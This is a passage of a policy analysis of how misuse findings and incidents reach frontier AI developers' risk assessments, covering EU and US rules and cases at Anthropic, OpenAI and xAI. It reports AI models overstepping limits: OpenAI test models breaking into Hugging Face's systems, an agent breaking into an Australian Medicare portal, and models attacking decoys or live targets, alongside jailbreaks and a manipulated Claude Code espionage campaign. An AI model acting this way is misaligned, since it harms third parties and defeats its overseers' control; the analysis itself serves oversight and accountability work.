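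The required contents differ even more. A California report must include the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A company could complete it without consulting its risk assessment. The EU Code requires the developer to analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The developer must also investigate serious incidents "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment", which connects the investigator's work to the assessor's more directly than anything in the American laws.

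The Code also addresses deleted logs. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it, and they give this as a reason to track relevant information beforehand. Signatories must keep their documentation on serious incidents for at least five years.

Reporting deadlines can encourage a company to start by asking its lawyers whether a case is reportable. If the lawyers say no, staff may feel they have dealt with the case, although nobody has compared it with the risk assessment.

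### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments in the companies' accord. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance with the accord.

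All five commitments are voluntary, including those with firm dates. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline, so a company could hire one in December and wait a long time for the results.

The internal team is the closest thing to an owner in the accord, but its stated task is broad, and a team isn't a person who must answer for a late finding. The controls seem to be aimed more at incidents caused by models, like the one involving Hugging Face, than at misuse. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

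A company could therefore keep every commitment without anyone on the new team reading a misuse file. An auditor with broad instructions might still ask where misuse findings go. The board committee could ask too, although its planned meeting is about compliance with the accord, not the risk assessment.

### A dangerous case that nobody has to report

The trained biologist from the discussion of triage, who used a jailbreak to work on a dangerous pathogen, is a good test case for all four instruments. Suppose investigators notice the misuse, ban the account and call the police before anyone is hurt, and the police find a laboratory but no weapon.

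The case is about as serious as misuse can be without an attack, but none of the deadlines in the table applies because no harm has occurred. Even the 24-hour rules in California and New York cover only critical safety incidents. The company would presumably call the police even without a deadline.

The case looks like a clear near miss, which the EU Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses are among the grounds for updating a Model Report, so a signatory would have to consider whether the case undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, though it might not have to change them. An assessor might reply, perhaps correctly, that the estimate already allowed for an occasional working jailbreak.

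A company that decides not to change its report should still record that decision. Signatories to the Code must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. Leaving the report unchanged after a near miss with a pathogen is arguably one of these decisions. If so, the Code requires something close to a recorded decision of "no change" with a reason, though only for cases this serious.

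Neither California's law nor New York's requires anyone to reconsider a risk assessment after a misuse finding unless the company's own framework does. The regular summaries of catastrophic risk under both laws wouldn't cover misuse by outside users, because they are limited to the company's internal use of its models.

Both laws do forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company later published a claim that it knew of no working jailbreak, the claim would be hard to defend, because its investigators had the biologist's file. The laws excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith, so the people who wrote the claim might escape blame if they hadn't heard of the case. But a careful lawyer would check with the investigators before publication, and that could bring the finding to the assessors, though only when the company next had something to publish.

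An investigator in California could also report the case through the anonymous channel if managers ignored it, and the directors would then hear about it within about three months. An investigator in New York would have to rely on the company's own policies.

**The White House Accord.** It contains no published commitment to reconsider an assessment after a case like this.

The student's jailbreak is harder to fit into the EU rules. The student had no laboratory and no wish to hurt anyone, so a company could reasonably deny that the case was a near miss. The company would have to reconsider its Model Report only if the jailbreak matched a condition listed in it or suggested that the assessment was materially inaccurate. Someone would have to compare the student's file with the assessment to recognise either, and the Code doesn't assign that comparison to anyone.

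## Cases in which findings from real use entered a risk decision

Neither the companies' published policies nor the law requires a particular person to compare misuse findings with the risk assessment, but evidence from real use has sometimes reached the people who make risk decisions. It helps to sort the public cases by what someone found, which formal document cites the finding, who made the decision, and what changed. A finding may have changed a decision, served only as context, or not appeared in any public record of a risk decision.

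Most findings that changed a decision were about the developers' own failures. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic raised two of its risk ratings and OpenAI paused part of its training after problems with safeguards and models. Misuse by outsiders had a smaller visible effect. It was one reason Anthropic decided to keep its logs for longer.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against theft of the model and its use for the most dangerous weapons. The decision is a useful comparison with cases based on real use because it rested on tests. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3, but Opus 4 did so much better than an earlier model in key tests that the company "could not rule out the need".

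Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the results of one of these tests. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% (±13 points). Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times the score without the model, or 70%. The Opus 4 score was below the threshold, but its margin of error extended past it. Participants with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (±11 points), clearly below the threshold, and Anthropic left Sonnet 4 under its older protections.

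Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. A misuse case can create enough doubt to trigger this requirement, just as a test can, but in this decision threat intelligence served as one of the safeguards. Anthropic hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. By February 2026, the firms were also looking for leaked access keys, especially from customers exempt from the biological filters.

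### The extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025

Later in 2025, Anthropic published two cases that might have raised similar doubts about cyberattacks. In August, it reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from and extort more than a dozen organisations, including healthcare providers and government bodies. In November, it reported a state-sponsored espionage campaign. According to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*, the attacker manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into trying to infiltrate targets around the world with little human intervention.

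The espionage case contributed to better safeguards. It scored highest in a study of banned accounts by Guru and colleagues, and Anthropic updated its classifiers after the study. An effect on a risk rating is harder to find, because Anthropic's Risk Reports have no rating for cyberattacks. In an appendix to the February report, Anthropic mentions its threat intelligence research on cyberattacks as context, among examples of valuable work outside the report's focus.

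The campaigns had no visible effect on the thresholds either. Anthropic gives reasons for each change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and up to May 2026 none of them is a misuse finding. The May revision changed the threshold for novel weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic thinks its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The change shows how much can depend on the company's understanding of attackers, a subject investigators know about.

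Anthropic changed the cyber tiers in its separate compliance framework in March 2026, but its stated reason is too general to show whether the campaigns influenced the change.

The investigators' largest body of evidence concerns cyber misuse, a risk that Anthropic's Risk Reports don't rate. One of Anthropic's criteria for choosing which risks to rate may help explain this. In the February report, Anthropic gives more weight to preventing threats that are hard to see coming, and it cites the possible lack of early warning as a reason to prioritise biological weapons. Cyber misuse provides plenty of warning, since investigators find new cases every month. By this criterion, frequent misuse findings are a reason to give a risk less priority. Anthropic also uses several other criteria and doesn't say that this one decided the matter.

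The investigators' view of attackers has changed a good deal since 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the method behind the espionage campaign had spread to every type of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

New test results have a clearer route into the risk assessment than findings from real use. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports test results on biological and chemical weapons and on automated AI research, and follows each set with a section on how it affects the most recent Risk Report. Anthropic could add a similar section on recent misuse cases.

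### Keeping logs for longer

Misuse helped change one decision in Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document on rud.is, reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from the use of its most capable models for 30 days. This would affect customers who had arranged for the company to keep none.

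Anthropic gives two reasons. First, a long hacking campaign or weapons project may consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. Second, in real cases, attackers took over a customer's account or access key and used it against that customer's own systems, employees or clients. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

This case answers all four questions. Investigators found a pattern of attacks, the Risk Report cites it, and the company is changing a safeguard. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. The change may be expensive, since rud.is expects some customers in highly regulated industries to leave. Evidently, misuse evidence can support a decision that may lose the company customers, at least when there is another argument for that decision.

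The attacks did not change a risk rating, though. According to rud.is, cyber caused more of the changes in the report than anything else, affecting monitoring, data retention and the rating for misaligned AI, even though cyberattacks still have no chapter or rating of their own.

### Two higher ratings in August 2026

The August report also contains the clearest case of a developer correcting a finished assessment. It concerns the eleven-month gap in the biological filters on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging of anything they would have flagged, so nobody could find dangerous conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

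Anthropic had a model search those transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

Besides fixing the setting, Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It acknowledged that its February assessment had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and it changed the rating for that month from "very low" to "low". The same reasoning would apply to the student's jailbreak, because a working jailbreak on a public forum is a reason to suspect that there are others.

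Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute ran a cyber test on several models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, with normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten of 122 runs, models acted against real targets on the live internet. Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in a report published 17 days after the last run. The report covered the period up to 15 July, so Anthropic chose to include the test results even though its own rules would have let it leave them for the next report.

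Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less certain, though it thought its existing arguments probably still supported "very low". It had not yet seen the transcripts of the test. Senior staff argued on both sides, according to a review by an instance of Mythos 5 that Anthropic published with the report. An investigator whose misuse case is still incomplete could cite this decision as a precedent for acting on doubt.

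The August report also describes misuse by insiders. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to one of these models, Mythos Preview, without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Neither The Next Web nor rud.is links the case to a change in a rating, so it seems to be one of the findings that a company cites as context.

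### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI relied on evaluations when it rated models such as GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cyber capability. It includes investigators' work among the safeguards for these models, listing "offline detection and threat disruption" alongside refusals and classifiers. Anthropic had earlier treated threat intelligence in much the same way, as a safeguard under ASL-3.

The decision to rate Astra Critical also came from tests, and OpenAI's announcement cites no misuse case. The most striking evidence came from a test with 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra found two more that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. Records of past misuse could not have shown this, because the public had not yet used the model.

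According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the rating led the company to isolate Astra more strictly, encrypt saved copies of it and require the model to pass alignment tests before staff used it internally. The company also strengthened protections against misuse. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic made a similar decision about Mythos 5. rud.is reports that pre-release tests showed a large advance in offensive cyber skills, and that Anthropic held the model back from general release until it had better safeguards. The most important cyber decisions at both companies therefore came from testing, so outsiders can learn little from them about whether a misuse finding would have had the same effect.

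### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face's systems shows how fast an event outside the laboratory can reach a company's leaders. Several OpenAI models, running in internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face's, with no malicious user involved.

OpenAI's security staff found the activity through an alert on 19 July and connected it the next day to an attack that Hugging Face had already made public. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July announcement that it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on new controls and their impact. This suggests the committee knew of the breach within about two days of the alert, which partly answers one of the questions Senator Blumenthal asked in September. A week later, OpenAI promised to go over the completed review with the committee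 and, under the Preparedness Framework, with the Safety Advisory Group. That promise commits OpenAI to bringing the incident to the group that judges risk assessments, a step that no published rule guarantees for a misuse finding.

#### What the breach changed

Astra's test results arrived during the same weeks, so it isn't easy to tell which changes the breach caused, but the GPT-6 Astra system card gives the order of events. OpenAI first introduced strict controls on training and testing because of the breach. Soon afterwards it determined that Astra might be Critical and tightened the controls further.

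OpenAI first stopped using frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, 40 days after the alert.

OpenAI also now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to the chief scientist, OpenAI had not monitored the model earlier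 because it underestimated what the model could do. The breach therefore corrected a mistaken belief about capability, as a good misuse finding might.

OpenAI probably decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework because of both the breach and Astra's results. Constantin attributes the decision to both, and according to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

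OpenAI also turned the incident into a test. Its researchers took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the breach and added decoy systems to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. Both models were tested without their normal cyber safeguards. OpenAI later cautioned that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Even so, by the beginning of September OpenAI had used the July incident to gather evidence about a new model. The red team could do the same with a misuse case.

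#### The weeks before the alert

OpenAI acted quickly on the finding only after it reached the right people. OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May, nearly eight weeks before the alert. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI concluded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

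OpenAI is strengthening its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The summary published in May left out most of these details. OpenAI presents the new rules as a response to warning signs of misalignment, so they may not help an investigator who has a misuse finding. But they show that the company can decide such questions when an incident makes them urgent.

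The breach was escalated because of several features that misuse cases often lack. Hugging Face was a known victim and had already told the public, and the same tests could have caused another breach the next day. In a misuse case, a ban removes much of the urgency.

After its own models breached real systems during tests, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models, as it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pause lasted several weeks while staff built a classifier to monitor them. Most of this training has since resumed, and so have the company's internal cyber tests.

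### Google's cases

Google has used misuse records to choose its cyber tests and to strengthen Gemini's safeguards. A Google case would belong in the first group if Google had cited a threat intelligence report in a model's safety report as a reason for its risk judgement, but it is unclear whether it has done so.

### The cases sorted

The table leaves out the ASL-3 decision and OpenAI's High and Critical ratings because they were based on tests. It also leaves out Google's cases because there is too little evidence to classify them.

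| What someone found | Formal document | Who decided | What changed | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers used customers' stolen accounts and keys | Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report | Anthropic is moving to keep data for longer | Changed a decision, along with another reason |
| Biological filters had been off for eleven months | The same report | The same two officers | February's rating rose from "very low" to "low" | Changed a decision |
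| Models attacked real targets during a cyber test | The same report | The same two officers, after internal disagreement | The misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low" | Changed a decision |
| OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face | GPT-6 Astra system card | OpenAI, which named no individual; a board committee oversaw the review | Training pause, wider monitoring and new incident rules | Changed a decision |
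| Contractors used a key they had no right to | Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report | The same two officers | Anthropic closed the route; no known effect on a rating | Cited as context |
| Criminals and spies ran the 2025 campaigns | None known to cite them as a reason for a rating or threshold | Unknown | Better safeguards after the study of banned accounts | No public trace in a rating or threshold |

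### Is silence evidence?

A developer could fairly object that the last row describes only what it published. Its staff may have discussed the 2025 campaigns and changed an internal estimate, or considered them carefully and decided to change nothing.

Important incidents can be missing from the public version of a risk assessment. The instance of Mythos 5 that reviewed Anthropic's August report had access to the company's internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the model objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment, and argued that the company could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. Someone reading only the public text could easily have concluded that no such incident had entered the assessment.

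If developers often disclose why they change risk ratings, silence about misuse is still some evidence that misuse findings didn't change them. Suppose a developer publicly credits misuse findings in 30% of the cases where they change a rating. The chance of seeing no mention of them would be 0.7², or 49%, if they had changed two ratings, and 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, if they had changed ten. On these invented figures, silence would be good evidence that misuse findings seldom change ratings, but very weak evidence that they never do. If the developer had a rule against mentioning misuse, silence would not be evidence either way.

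Anthropic and OpenAI are willing to publish some embarrassing findings. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters even though its search had found no clear harm. Both companies have better reasons than embarrassment to keep misuse cases private, since the details might help the next attacker or expose a partner's source. But a company could still report that a misuse case raised or lowered a risk estimate without describing the method or the user.

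## Cases in which the handoff failed

Failed handoffs usually become public when victims go to court or a government releases its emails, so the public record overrepresents warnings that never reached the police or the people affected. People are unlikely to sue over an outdated estimate in a risk assessment, so the public rarely learns when a misuse finding never reached the assessment.

### Tumbler Ridge

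On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then five students and an educational assistant at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

- June 2025: An automated system flags the account, whose user has described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discuss alerting the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI bans the account and doesn't alert them.
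- 10 February 2026: The attack takes place.
- 11 February: OpenAI meets officials from British Columbia and, they say, doesn't mention the ban. It asks the next day for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*.
- 20 February: OpenAI says publicly that it had considered telling the police, AP (2026) reports.
- 26 February: O’Leary (2026), a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, states that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its current rules.
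- April: Sam Altman apologises to the town. The province's premier, David Eby, calls the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", Fortune (2026) reports. The families of seven victims sue.
- September: People who were at the school file thirty more complaints, and British Columbia sues too.
- 30 October: OpenAI announces new limits on violent conversations and promises regular public reports.

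OpenAI says the chats did not meet its threshold for telling the police about a user, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It says it found no credible or imminent planning. It has since made the criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack.

OpenAI had started revising its criteria for calling the police with outside experts "several months" before O'Leary's letter, quite possibly before the attack. A company that loosens such criteria could review its recent bans for any it would now report. By OpenAI's own account, the Tumbler Ridge ban would have been one of them. O'Leary doesn't mention such a review.

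Accounts differ on who decided in June 2025 not to tell the RCMP. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP, but the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the investigators report to him and called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. British Columbia's lawsuit blames Altman and other leaders, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

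In all of these versions, detection and investigation worked, and the case stopped at escalation. Some OpenAI staff knew about the chats, but the RCMP didn't. The police had their own information from the attacker's history of mental health contacts with them. Nobody had both sets of information, though it is impossible to know whether the police would have prevented the attack if they had.

Some details of the case are relevant to an assessment of catastrophic risk, even though eight deaths wouldn't by themselves change one. The attacker opened a second account after the ban, and OpenAI discovered it only after the attacker's name became public. Any assessment that counts bans as a safeguard assumes that they keep people out, but a banned biologist could come back in the same way. According to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’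 about OpenAI*, a journalist has also found that ChatGPT taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. If those chats were in the account that staff reviewed in June 2025, the company had evidence of a safeguard failure, regardless of what it decided about the police.

#### What OpenAI changed

In February, OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would give the police direct contacts, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically check the thresholds its automated systems use to flag violence.

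The October update went further. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone fixates on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. ChatGPT will also stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

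OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. The number may mean that more warnings now get through, or it may only mean that more people use ChatGPT. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples of violence-related harm and "what we're learning" from them. Risk assessors could also learn from those examples, but neither news report mentions a role for assessors.

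### Biological questions to GPT-5

Another set of cases at OpenAI is directly relevant to GPT-5's risk rating. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in summer 2025 OpenAI flagged the model as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release. Hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons, and some got step-by-step guides that employees thought high school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't tell the authorities, and the law didn't require it to. That autumn, it lowered GPT-5's risk rating.

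OpenAI lowered its risk rating while the misuse findings pointed to higher risk. It may have had good reasons. New tests might have shown that the guides didn't work, and a recipe for a poison is far from a weapon that kills thousands. Some of the questions probably came after the downgrade, and those would have been a reason to reconsider it.

The Decoder's account does not establish whether the people who lowered the rating had seen the suspended users' conversations. If they had, an explanation of why the conversations didn't affect the rating is missing. If they hadn't, the findings behind the ban never reached them, and this would be the clearest known example of a failed handoff.

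### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, after trying and failing to get non-public data from a government institute. The agent was running inside the company, without the usual safeguards of a public model, so the breach wasn't user misuse. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patients' records.

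The case is useful because its dates are unusually precise. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government released in November.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
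| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the flaw is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute have heard by about this date | 92 |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently had no record of the breach. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident, so the delay up to then was a failure of detection. The handoff failed over the next 29 days, when the security team knew about the breach but the victim did not. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account. It accepts that it should have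 shared its preliminary findings sooner.

An investigator could easily make the same mistake with a misuse finding, because it feels responsible to wait until the case is complete before sharing it. Until then, the person who needs the finding can't plan around it.

The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Bot Mutiny also relays the Guardian's report that Altman had met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier that month and, according to Marles, didn't mention the breach. Altman may have chosen not to raise it, or nobody may have told him, which would mean that a record in the security team's files hadn't reached the top of the company weeks later.

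Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called OpenAI's delay "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). His government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and is planning AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI's September process for incidents its models cause might not have shortened the delay much, because it allows more time for cases that involve third parties, as this one did.

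### Grok's sexualised images

From late December 2025, people on the social network X asked Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, and Grok posted the results publicly. Most of the people in the photographs were women, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million such images in eleven days.

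X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, had written that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. His statement treated the images as offences by users, which a platform can answer with bans, and did not address whether the company should have released the tool in that form.

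xAI's risk framework did not visibly cover this kind of harm. The harm was not among the examples xAI gave in August 2025 of risks that would have owners, or among the abilities the company later tested in Grok 4.20. The published framework contained no estimate that even a full count of the three million images could have contradicted. The handoff therefore failed at translation. It is unclear whether anyone at xAI had raised the problem before December.

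European law requires the platform to assess such harms. On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into X, partly to determine whether it had properly assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them to its service in the EU. At a company that runs both the model and the platform, each team could reasonably have thought the other team's risk assessment would cover the images.

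### Why findings stop

Most of the causes below contributed to more than one failed handoff. Each has an early sign that staff could notice well before anything goes wrong in public.

#### The case closes at the ban

OpenAI's reviewers had to decide only whether the Tumbler Ridge account broke the rules and whether to call the police. *Our commitment to community safety*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, still describes review outcomes that concern only the user. Staff can dismiss the flag, ban the account or send the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI discloses most bans, even those for violence, only to the user. OpenAI says it improves its models and detection in response to how people use them, but reviewers don't have to consider such improvements when they decide a case.

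One early sign of a failed handoff is that case logs nearly always end with a ban. Another is that the same person appears in several closed files under different accounts.

#### No risk category fits

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said it would manage the risk through other measures, including rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Investigators who uncover influence campaigns are therefore one of the main defences against a risk that the framework no longer rates. Even if the campaigns became much more effective, they would not trigger any capability threshold.

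A company can reasonably keep its framework for catastrophes narrow, but it needs another process for serious cases that fall outside it. If investigators file these cases under "other", or stretch the nearest category to get a form accepted, the company's categories are probably too narrow.

#### Privacy rules keep the evidence out of reach

At OpenAI, the people who review flagged conversations have limited access to user data and work inside secure systems. This protects users but also means that a risk assessor usually can't read the flagged conversation. Even data the company has kept may be unavailable to assessors. When a court order in its dispute with The New York Times required OpenAI to preserve users' chats, the company said it could use them only to meet its legal obligations, and that only a small legal and security team could see them.

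Inside the company, the problem first appears as a series of requests for information that can't be met. An assessor asks how far a banned user got and learns that the logs are gone or that nobody is allowed to share them. If half the fields in a translated finding are marked "unknown", it's worth asking whether the investigator didn't know or wasn't allowed to say.

#### Nobody has to receive the finding

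OpenAI emailed Services Australia, but no particular person was required to read the email that day. Findings can stall inside a company for the same reason. Kwon says the investigators report to him, while OpenAI's research leaders for biological and cyber capabilities report to the head of safety. A misuse finding therefore has to pass from one part of the company to another, and the chief executive may be the lowest-ranking person with authority over both.

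If an investigator has to ask in a staff chat, "who should I send this to?", the handoff process has a gap. The same is true if staff forward a case four times and every recipient says thanks without acting on it.

#### Reorganisation

The evidence that team changes cause findings to be lost is weaker. No public case shows this happening, and OpenAI denies having disbanded its Preparedness team. But investigators often rely on knowing whom to call, and a team change can quickly make that knowledge out of date. Warning signs include a procedure that still lists a post nobody holds, or a mailing list whose members have all moved to other work.

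#### Commercial pressure

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's executives told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. This concern is reasonable, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens is useless to people who study them. But a company that mainly wanted to keep customers would give the same reason, and an outsider can't tell which motive OpenAI had. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make a blunter accusation about public relations, which OpenAI denies.

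Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs a non-profit that studies AI risks, told Bond that the people who check the safety systems also profit from them. Staff may first notice commercial pressure in who attends the meetings about whether to pass a case on. If communications or sales staff regularly join those meetings, or if most downgrades of risk ratings happen shortly before a launch, someone should ask why.

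### The case for a high bar

Developers have serious reasons not to pass on every worrying conversation. Nearly all of OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users have done nothing wrong, but many write about anger, fear or violent fiction. OpenAI has argued that reporting people too readily can distress young people and their families, according to Radio Big Boy's *OpenAI Didn't Contact Police About Mass Shooter's Chatbot Conversations* (2026). In 2025 it cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

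Users also objected angrily when OpenAI disclosed that it scans conversations and may report some of them, as Al-Sibai describes in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. If people who are close to violence stop confiding in the chatbot, the company loses its chance to notice them or steer them towards help.

False positives are another reason for caution. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 500 out of 500 million users are planning an attack, and that an automated system flags 90% of them and 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag 450 planners and about 50,000 harmless people. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the harmless people and kept 90% of the planners, 405 planners and about 500 harmless people would remain. If police visited everyone who remained, more than half of the visits would be to people who weren't planning anything.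 Any search for something so rare has the same problem.

A mistaken referral can seriously harm the person reported. OpenAI cited the case of a Brazilian farmer as an example of a useful referral. Police arrested him after he allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that the farmer spent 54 days in custody and that his lawyer says he is innocent. The lawyer also complains that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but it may also have put a man in jail based on only his side of the conversation.

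Most of these objections are about telling the police, and they are much weaker when the recipient is a risk assessor in the same company. An assessor doesn't need the user's name and can't arrest anyone. Telling an assessor still intrudes on the user's privacy, because more employees learn what the user wrote, and a detailed description can identify someone even without a name. That is a reason to send a short summary instead of the whole chat. But the threshold for asking whether safeguards worked should be lower than the threshold for calling the police, so OpenAI could have decided against calling the RCMP in June 2025 and still asked that week whether its safeguards had worked.

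## Assigning an owner and an escalation path

A developer that wants misuse findings to reach its risk assessment has to decide who is responsible for getting them there. It could choose a single officer who runs the safety framework, a preparedness team that reports to an advisory group, the person who leads incident response, or an independent risk function whose work internal auditors check. Anthropic has such an officer. OpenAI has used a preparedness team and has an incident response plan. Independent risk functions are common in banks.

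A good owner needs access to the case data and the authority to reopen a finished assessment. The owner should have no stake in product launches and should receive findings quickly. None of the four designs does well on all of these criteria.

### A single officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves each Risk Report together with the chief executive, so hardly anyone is better placed to reopen one. A single person can also act without waiting for a committee to meet. But the officer may lack case data, because no published rule requires anyone to send them misuse findings.

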